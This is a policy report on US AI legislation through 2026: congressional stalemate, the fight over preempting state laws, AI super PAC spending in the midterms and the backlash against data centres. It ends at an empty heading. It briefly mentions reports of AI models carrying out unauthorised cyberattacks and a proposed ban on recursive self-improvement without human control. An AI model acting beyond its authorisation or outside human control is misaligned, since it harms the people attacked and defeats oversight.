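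The parties' opposed diagnoses of the technology industry explain the stalemate over Section 230 but little else. Both parties agreed that companies collected too much data, and Thune and Klobuchar wanted AI testing to prevent the same catastrophes. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that members disagree about how serious AI's dangers are, both within and between parties. Lawmakers who distrust a company for different reasons can still agree on a rule, as long as it doesn't require them to decide whose reason is right.

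Distrust of the enforcer comes up more often. The Kids Online Safety Act lost support on both sides because of fears that the other party's officials would abuse its vague powers. In 2024 Cruz objected to a testing institute that worked for Biden, but two years later a Republican was sponsoring the same text. The Great American AI Act would also have renewed, until 2035, a law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. Congress had failed to agree on a long renewal partly because some members objected to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which conservatives accuse of policing speech, even though the law has little to do with speech.

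The same distrust contributes to the argument over lawsuits. Democrats want a private right to sue partly because a regulator may be weak, captured by industry or controlled by the other party. They can point to the TikTok law, which Congress passed in April 2024 with large majorities from both parties to force the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. When the law took effect in January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order several times until a sale went through a year later. Members negotiating an AI law now have to consider whether the president will enforce it.

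Some evidence suggests that industry lobbying explains why Congress passes so little. Companies did not fight the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed, and the 2018 exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking passed after the main internet trade group dropped its opposition. In January 2022 a Senate committee voted 16 to 6 for a bill to stop the largest platforms favouring their own products, but the industry campaigned hard against it and Schumer never scheduled a floor vote. There is also evidence that politicians fear the industry. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a complaint to Politico that AI companies spend huge amounts "on defeating anybody who wants legislative regulation".

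Lobbying doesn't explain every outcome. TikTok lobbied intensely in 2024 and lost. Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, while a trade group that represents Meta and Google opposed it. The objections that stopped the 2022 privacy bill came from people who thought it was too weak. And in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI laboratories were asking for slower development, yet no bill advanced. Lobbying is probably most effective against bills that already have sincere opponents. Congress has so many places to stop a bill that a company needs to persuade only one doubtful chairman rather than a majority. It can also give each party the argument that worries that party most.

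The veto cannot explain the older failures, because Biden was president then and had urged the House to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. Congress can also override a veto. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But Congress passes that bill every year, and Trump had three weeks left in office.

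Trump's veto power has affected AI legislation even though he has not used it. Any meaningful regulation would have to survive his veto, as Basu noted in September, and a Republican leader gains little by dividing his party over a bill that the president may reject. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) likewise linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition. Thune was more hopeful, telling Axios that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Nobody can be sure what Trump would sign, because Congress has never sent him an AI safety bill. But the Senate talks also failed over how strict the bill should be.

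The four explanations are largely compatible. Distrust of the enforcer and disputes over state law make a bill hard to write, and lobbyists and leaders then have many chances to stop it. Since 2025, the veto has also discouraged Congress from trying to pass one.

### After the election

Because Democrats won the November 2026 elections, party leaders who say they want AI laws will control the voting schedule in both chambers from January. Days after the election, Democrats were preparing bills on the energy costs of data centres and on AI companies' liability for their products, according to a Reuters report relayed in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026). Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations" that would also foster innovation.

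AI has also become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men asking what they would do about AI. He complained that the Senate is acting too slowly and suggested independent evaluation of models, a select committee devoted to AI, and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves without human control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

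Van Hollen answered with a plan to pass bills that already have bipartisan support, set up a joint House-Senate committee, and give existing committees a larger role in oversight. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that his bills would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for harm. He also wants a full Senate vote on the platform bill that Schumer did not schedule in 2022.

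Supporters of independent evaluators and liability rarely mention that auditors and courts would do much of the enforcing, so the law would depend less on officials whom Trump appoints. But Republicans have refused private lawsuits more often than any other feature, and Democrats still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and 11 to override a veto. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but that would gain them little while Trump can veto what they pass.

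Only the committees in these plans can be created without the president's signature. Even before the election, House Democrats were considering a select committee with the power to subpoena testimony and documents, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that in late November Senate Democrats were still debating the quickest way to set rules. Committees can bring out facts that companies would rather keep private, as Haugen's testimony and the Cicilline investigation did, but laws do not reliably follow. After that investigation, the House Judiciary Committee approved six competition bills in 2021, and Congress enacted only the two most modest, on merger fees and on where states may bring their cases.

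By early December Democrats were still describing what they would do in the new year. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) attributes their new urgency to models that solve complex problems independently and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Trump wants a national rule to replace the states' laws, so a bargain is conceivable in which Democrats get compulsory testing and he gets limits on state laws. The 2022 privacy bill rested on a similar exchange, and its opponents were Democrats from California, the state with the most to give up. California also has a law on frontier models to protect, and two of the House Democrats most involved in AI policy, Lofgren and Ted Lieu, represent the state.

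## The fight over state AI laws

State legislatures have passed many AI laws while Congress has passed few. The states enacted 145 in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, according to figures from the tracking firm MultiState reported by S&P Global. President Trump wants Congress to replace many of these laws with one light national standard, and in the meantime he has used lawsuits, grants and private pressure against them. Some of his most determined opponents are Republican state legislators.

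### How AI bills became partisan

Early AI bills in the states often had support from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied what turned some of these bills into party fights from 2019 to 2022. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%.

Of the legislators who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans saw AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. But 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. The gap between the parties also depended on how AI would be used. They held similar views of software that recommends posts on social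 media, but 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

Jacobson and colleagues then followed four laws through hearings and votes. One was Idaho's 2019 law on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original bill required proof that such software was free of bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed, and a witness for the state's defence lawyers called it a theoretical problem that mattered less than the unfairness of cash bail. The bill barely got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped the bias requirement and kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed that version unanimously.

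The bill's main outside supporter was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds. Software that helped judges release people without bail threatened those companies' business. Republican legislators who usually listen to industry can therefore support regulation when they hear from an industry that AI may displace.

In 2019 Illinois became the first state to regulate AI in hiring. The law, which passed with support from both parties, required employers who used AI to assess video interviews to tell applicants and get their consent. Two years later legislators amended it so that employers who relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person had to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment carried no penalties, and one Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each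 chamber voted against it.

Colorado's 2021 law required insurers to test whether their pricing software discriminated against protected groups. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil-rights and consumer groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. The 2022 law stopped schools and police from acquiring new facial recognition systems while the state wrote rules. It was stricter than the insurance law, yet some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it. Six academics testified for it, and only two witnesses, both from the security industry, testified against it.

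Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things can cause a party split: how supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into. Defining the problem as racial bias divided legislators in all the states, while defining it as secrecy united them. Requirements to inform people were less divisive than requirements to report data. Testimony from academics reduced division, as did presenting facial recognition as a matter for schools as well as police. A bill on a new subject can often fit into several policy areas, and skilled sponsors choose the least contentious one.

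The cases cannot show how much each trigger matters, because several triggers usually changed at once. Idaho comes closest to a fair test, since the same legislators considered the same bill with and without its language on bias. But the amendment also removed a demanding technical requirement, so some legislators may have changed their minds because of cost rather than race. The cases also exclude any bill that a party fight killed, since all four bills became law.

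Only about 43 Democrats took part in the survey, so it could easily have missed a difference between the parties of less than roughly 18 points. The finding that both parties wanted to regulate immediately is therefore less certain than the 29-point gap over formal regulation. The legislators who responded were also probably more interested in AI than those who didn't, and none were from California or Texas.

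*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of elected county, city and township officials, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. In both years Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms and benefits from AI but differed more over what to do about them.

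Officials could agree that "AI should be regulated by the government" without supporting any particular rule, and Democrats were more favourable to most of the specific policies in the survey. Most of the officials also had little stake in the answer, since 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. The survey ended in 2023, before Trump made opposition to state AI laws his policy, but it shows that many Republican officeholders had become open to regulation by then without any lead from their national party.

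### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax cuts and spending. Democrats could not block a budget bill in the Senate, but the rules for these bills exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senate sponsors, led by Ted Cruz, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Under the Senate version, states that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Later changes also tied the ban to federal money for extending broadband (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*).

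Cruz argued that many different state rules would hurt small businesses and slow the country in its race with China. He also said that states could still protect consumers under the ban without giving the left "a backdoor to push their woke social agenda", according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). This extended the conservative complaint about content moderation to the states, on the theory that a Democratic legislature could use an anti-discrimination law to force political bias into AI.

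The ban still lost Republican votes. Axios (2025) reported that some senators valued their own states' AI laws and some worried about the broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had to weigh both concerns. Her state regulates AI in schools and restricts AI-generated imitations of real people, a serious matter for Nashville's musicians. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child protection and deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people), but she withdrew from the deal within days. She told MeriTalk she feared the ban would let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

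On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, to remove the ban. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the ban was almost certain to lose once the deal collapsed, and its supporters gave up nothing by voting with the majority. Blackburn herself did not oppose preemption in principle. She told MeriTalk that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed national rules on children's safety and privacy that would override them. Many senators objected to a ban that would have removed state rules without replacing them.

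Republican leaders tried to attach another version to the annual defence bill that autumn. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, and the leaders gave up in early December.

### The December 2025 order

Trump acted alone on 11 December 2025. In Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave these main instructions:

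- the attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and deny those states part of their federal broadband money;
- other agencies must consider putting similar conditions on their grants;
- the Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard, and the FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law;
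- White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Federal law overrides state law only if Congress enacted it or gave an agency the authority to issue it. Alan Butler, head of the civil-liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The order therefore depends on persuading judges, withholding money or frightening legislators.

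Like Cruz, Trump complained of fifty conflicting sets of rules. He also objected that some states were making companies build "ideological bias" into their models. He cited a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force a model to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups.

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, developers had to disclose how they tested these systems and reduced bias. They also had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of finding that a system had discriminated or probably would. Each violation could cost $20,000. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the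 law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The department's intervention appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law since the order, according to another law firm, Proskauer (2026).

On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the case, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement law that mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Colorado's Democrats had their own doubts about the original law. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have enforced it, had called it "really problematic", and legislators had already been trying to amend it.

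The threat to broadband money is larger and legally weaker. The programme is worth $42.45 billion, and Lawfare estimates that after the administration cut its costs, more than $21 billion remained that states could use for purposes other than building networks. States Newsroom reported that New Mexico was still waiting for $293 million, 43% of its total, and wanted to spend some of it on training workers and connecting schools and libraries. But Congress decides what conditions apply to federal grants, and the Supreme Court has held that conditions must be clear when states accept the money and must relate to its purpose. Trump's order claims that conflicting AI laws undermine the networks the programme pays for, but a court might not accept that a rule about chatbots is closely enough related to building them.

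The administration has been slow to test its powers. Officials had expected to explain by 11 March which laws counted as "onerous", but had not done so by late May, according to longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) (BEAD is the broadband programme). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in mid-June that there was still no sign that the White House had sued a state on its own or withheld money. On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a draft statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

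### The White House and Doug Fiefia

The administration had more success with private pressure on Republican legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, once managed a team at Google that helped companies use its early AI models. He came away thinking large technology firms cared about profit rather than people. In 2025, with the support of other Republican legislators, he wrote to Utah's senators to oppose the moratorium (FOX 13 News, *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*).

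His bill in the 2026 session, HB 286, would have made developers of frontier models publish safety and child-protection plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raised concerns. A House committee approved it unanimously. A conservative opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), defended the bill as measured because it created no new agency and no new right to sue. New agencies and new rights to sue had made Republicans in Congress wary of earlier technology bills.

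On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but did not explain what was wrong with it. The Utah House's Republican majority leader later moved to set the bill aside during debate, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo for creating enough confusion to kill the bill.

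More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on 3 March asking him to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They cited the exceptions in his own order, including one for child safety. As written, those exceptions give little protection, because they limit only what the White House may ask Congress to preempt. They do not stop the task force from suing or the Commerce Department from listing a law. Fiefia's bill also went well beyond child safety. Daniel McCay, the Republican state senator Fiefia was challenging, objected to its rules on whistleblowers and public disclosure. He said it would have "driven Utah out of the AI innovation business", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026), an Associated Press profile of Fiefia.

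Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* that other Utah AI bills that session, on nonconsensual deepfakes and companion chatbots, kept advancing. The White House seems to have objected mainly to rules on how companies develop the most advanced models.

During his primary campaign, Fiefia told supporters that defending states' rights was especially important when a fellow Republican was president. He also campaigned against money from technology executives and AI super PACs. On 23 June he beat McCay by 7,038 votes to 3,088, winning 69.5% of the vote, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he planned to keep working on AI in the state Senate.

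Fiefia won after defying the White House on AI, but it is hard to say how much that helped him. Other prominent Republicans in the legislature lost the same night, including the Senate president, Stuart Adams. Ballard (2026), in *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*, links that defeat to anger over data centres. Fiefia credited his win to listening to voters, who most often raised the cost of living, growth and children's safety online, according to the Utah Foundation. Celeste Maloy, a Republican member of Congress from Utah, also won her primary after boasting that she had resisted the White House on state AI laws. But a committee funded by Anthropic had spent nearly $1 million supporting her, Deseret News (2026) reported.

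### What each party's states have passed

The laws that worry AI developers most come from states that Democrats control. The table compares some of the main laws and bills.

| State | Party in control | Law or bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Democratic | RAISE Act: similar duties for frontier developers | Signed in December 2025 |
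| Illinois | Democratic | Similar duties, plus an independent audit | Passed almost unanimously in 2026 |
| Colorado | Democratic | Duties to prevent discrimination by AI | Replaced by a milder law in May 2026 |
| Texas | Republican | Ban on AI built to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm | In force since January 2026 |
| Utah | Republican | HB 286: safety plans and whistleblower protection | Abandoned in 2026 |
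| Florida | Republican | Parental controls and protection of people's likenesses | Passed the Senate in March 2026, but House leaders refused a vote |

The Texas and Colorado laws differ as the earlier case studies would predict. The Texas bill initially resembled Colorado's, but legislators narrowed it to cover only intentional discrimination, while Colorado's law also covered systems that produced unequal results by accident. Republicans in both states could accept a rule against deliberate discrimination, which existing law already prohibited in many settings, far more easily than a duty to search for hidden bias.

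Bills on frontier models have not divided legislators in the same way. Utah's bill was similar to New York's RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS, and in Illinois Republicans joined Democrats in voting for independent audits. These bills deal with catastrophes, so their supporters can avoid the argument over race. Republicans who resist them tend to do so because of Trump or the cost to business.

Party still predicts how much AI legislation a state attempts. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 AI bills from the 2025 state sessions to find which combinations of conditions, including voters' party leanings, the governor's party, income and age, go with many or few bills. States with many bills tended to be either Democratic and young, or rich with a Democratic governor. States with mostly Republican voters tended to have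 few bills whatever their other conditions. So did states with old and relatively poor populations, including several that Democrats often win.

Some of the difference may come from the resources legislatures have. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) compared 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and found that those with well-paid, well-staffed legislatures introduced more AI bills. Six of the ten best-resourced legislatures were Democratic, while eight of the ten with the fewest resources were Republican. Republican Texas still ranked seventh for AI bills, and Democratic New Jersey ranked thirteenth despite having one of the best-resourced legislatures. Both studies counted bills introduced, most of which never become law, so they are better evidence of legislators' interest in AI than of the laws states pass.

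### Parties or levels of government

A serious argument for preemption, which does not depend on party, is that a few large states can set the rules for the whole country, because a developer will rarely build a separate model for New York. Voters in Utah could then be subject to rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. S&P Global reports that Republicans in Congress complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that New York's law would make the state a "de facto national regulator". But California, New York and Illinois have passed similar rules for frontier models, each borrowing from earlier laws, so the fifty conflicting regimes that Trump described have not appeared for those models.

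Two Republican members of the House, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, led that letter, which Evans's office published. Both represent states that Democrats control, so a federal override would free their constituents' businesses from laws their party could not stop. Republicans who run their own states have more to lose from an override. Governor Ron DeSantis wants to regulate AI, and his bill passed Florida's Senate, but the Republican speaker of Florida's House, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view. People's views on federal power often depend on which government their side controls, but DeSantis and Fiefia are exceptions, since their party holds the White House as well as their states.

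Democrats also defend state power inconsistently. Many supported a national privacy law in 2022 that would have displaced state laws, and Lori Trahan's current proposal would let stronger state AI laws stand while overriding weaker ones. In practice, her proposal would protect California's and New York's choices and limit those of states that prefer lighter rules.

The dispute over preemption is therefore mainly between the White House and the states, and it divides Republicans more than Democrats. The dispute over what AI laws should contain is more partisan, especially when a bill mentions discrimination. Trump's campaign against state AI laws has begun to connect the two disputes. Democratic legislators can ignore a White House memo, and one sponsor of the Illinois bill dismissed his order by saying her state was "pretty independent". Republican legislators have to consider his influence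 over their voters, donors and colleagues. The Associated Press reported that bills stalled in Louisiana and Missouri because of the administration's resistance, and the Ohio sponsor of a ban on legal personhood for AI had to rework it.

Some of those bills might have failed anyway. Industry lobbyists oppose AI and privacy bills in states of both parties. In Vermont, 166 of the 482 registered lobbyists weighed in on a single privacy bill, which the governor vetoed. Democratic governors have also vetoed or weakened AI legislation they thought would drive companies away. But if pressure from Washington stops only the Republican bills, frontier AI laws will exist only in Democratic states, and voters may see them as a Democratic cause even though Republicans wrote some of the earliest versions. That could happen even if every court rejects the order, because the White House stopped Utah's bill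 without using any legal power.

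## Money, data centres and the 2026 midterms

The White House stopped Utah's bill by pressing legislators, while technology companies and investors tried to influence who would be elected next. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Some wanted fewer rules for AI and others wanted more. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

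### Who paid, and for what

Most of the money came from two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The network raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

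Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and five other Anthropic employees, who together gave about $2.2 million.

Each network has one super PAC for Democratic races, another for Republican ones, and an affiliated non-profit that can keep its donors secret. Anthropic has disclosed giving $20 million to Public First's non-profit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections. The condition may have made little difference, since a non-profit can use one donor's money for lobbying and another's for campaigns. By the end of September, the non-profit had given about $15 million to Public First's Democratic super PAC, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

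The table shows how each network divided its spending on candidates. The figures for Leading the Future cover the whole campaign. The figures for Public First come from Citation Needed's *Public First* and run to 22 October.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Number of races | 50 | 14 |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million (28%) | $15.6 million (67%) |
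| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million (50%) | $6.5 million (28%) |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million (22%) | None |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.8 million (4%) |

Transformer puts the final spending of Public First's Democratic arm at $18.5 million, which would bring the whole network to about $26 million.

Public First looks like a Democratic group in this table mainly because of one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th District in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier models. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, which was all of its spending against Democrats. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him by White's count, and $15 million by Transformer's. Outside that race, both networks spent more supporting Republicans than supporting Democrats. Republicans controlled Congress at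 the time, so Public First needed some of them to pass a safety bill.

Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and whom neither network had backed. On election night Lasher told the companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", Fortune (2026) reported. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" in an article that the campaign group Encode reposted. He argued that the race had shown how much money the safety movement could raise, and that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

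The race also used up much of Public First's money. Carson had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but by 22 October the network had spent in only 14.

Other technology money had different aims. Meta funded super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and it backed another with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Brockman personally gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Elon Musk spent far more. The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026), an opinion article, puts his spending at $474 million, six times the total for all AI super PACs and well above what he spent in 2024. But Musk was trying to elect Republicans generally, so his losses are weak evidence of how voters judged AI.

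### How safe seats raise a win rate

Reports on the election often cite a figure of about $250 million, which combines AI and cryptocurrency money. The figure comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). About $170 million of it was cryptocurrency spending, so quoting the total as AI's share overstates that share about threefold.

The AI and crypto industries use the same method. Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, the main crypto network, and the two share a strategist. After the election, Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White checked this by separating close races from the rest. *Election results*, another page of her tracker, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it "toss-up" or "lean", and as a likely or safe win for one side if they rate it "likely" or "solid".

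Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing causes. In competitive general-election races, its candidates won one of four. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, from returning to the Senate, but he won.

A super PAC can produce a high success rate on purpose. Suppose it spends $100,000 supporting each of nine candidates who are certain to win, and $10 million on a close race that its candidate loses. It can truthfully announce a 90% success rate, although it spent 92% of its money on the race it lost. Supporting sure winners isn't necessarily wasteful, because it rewards friendly politicians and may get the donors a hearing later. But those wins don't show that the money changed any result.

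Sledge calculated in late October that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. A researcher at Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres. Fear of a backlash may explain why the groups held back, though a group may also save its money because it expects its candidates to lose for other reasons.

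The advertisements are also weak evidence of public opinion on AI, because many avoided the subject. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on a commercial that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won his primary. His voters may have liked his loyalty to Trump without knowing that an AI group had paid for the message.

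### The results in November

Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The Senate gains were in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Democrats and their allies had held 47 seats, so seven gains without a loss would give them 54. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa from Republicans.

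The Leading the Future network spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews. Part of the money came from Building the Future, a super PAC the network set up late in the campaign to help candidates who favoured data centres. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Andrews's advertisements presented Graham as more interested in promoting the president's data centre than in reducing living costs.

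The money may not have hurt Graham. Republicans lost Senate seats that night in six other states, including Kansas, which had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1932. A swing that large could have defeated her even without any argument about AI. Still, she lost despite the $5.2 million, and Andrews could cite it as evidence for the charge that she was on the industry's side.

The ballot measures showed voters' views more clearly because they dealt with data centres directly. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 of them, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 20,000 homes, and five others banned all data centres. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to the city's charter. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota,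 where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres.

Some of the 41 measures were binding bans, while others, in Illinois and New Jersey, were advisory questions. The votes took place only where someone had put the subject on the ballot, often because a developer had already proposed a project, so the results cannot show that 40 of every 41 American towns would vote the same way. But a Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their own community, so the opposition is not confined to those places.

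### Why people in both parties oppose data centres

The most common complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity bills. When one opens, the local utility may need new power stations and transmission lines, and in much of the country it recovers their cost from all its customers through rates that state regulators approve. Wholesale power prices also rise if demand grows faster than supply. Regulators can prevent some of these increases by setting separate rates for large users, but residents have to trust them to do so.

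Many data centres also evaporate water to cool their machines, which matters most in dry places or where the local supply is already short. They take up a lot of land, and their fans and back-up generators make noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also cites pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. Supporters point to construction work, investment and property-tax revenue, though the revenue shrinks if the state has granted a tax break to attract the project. In Ohio, Brown attacked his opponent, Jon Husted, for recruiting data centres and giving them tax breaks as lieutenant governor.

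These objections differ from distrust of technology firms because they do not depend on who owns the building. Ohio's limits are set in megawatts, and a measure that passed in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, including a factory. A person who uses ChatGPT every day and trusts OpenAI could vote for either rule, and banning a warehouse of servers would not address a complaint that Facebook censors conservatives. Distrust of the firms still strengthens the opposition, since residents who distrust a company will also doubt its promises about bills, water and jobs.

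Republicans can easily object to local harm without accepting a progressive view of big business. Defiance, Piqua and Upper Sandusky all approved data centre bans, and all three are in Ohio counties that Trump won easily in 2024. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Trump won about 55% of the state's vote in 2024, so if respondents resembled that electorate, nearly half of his voters must have supported the ban, even if all other voters did too.

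*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also reports concern about local control, a traditional conservative cause. Towns can act on this concern more easily than on distrust of Meta, because they can control land use but cannot regulate Facebook.

Politicians in Washington are more divided by party than these voters. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour) in five areas. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican members are following Trump, who has promoted data-centre construction, even though this is the AI issue on which their own voters have most reason to disagree. Some Republicans have noticed this, and before the election a Trump-backed super PAC was attacking Democrats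 for their own links to data centres.

### What the election says about AI

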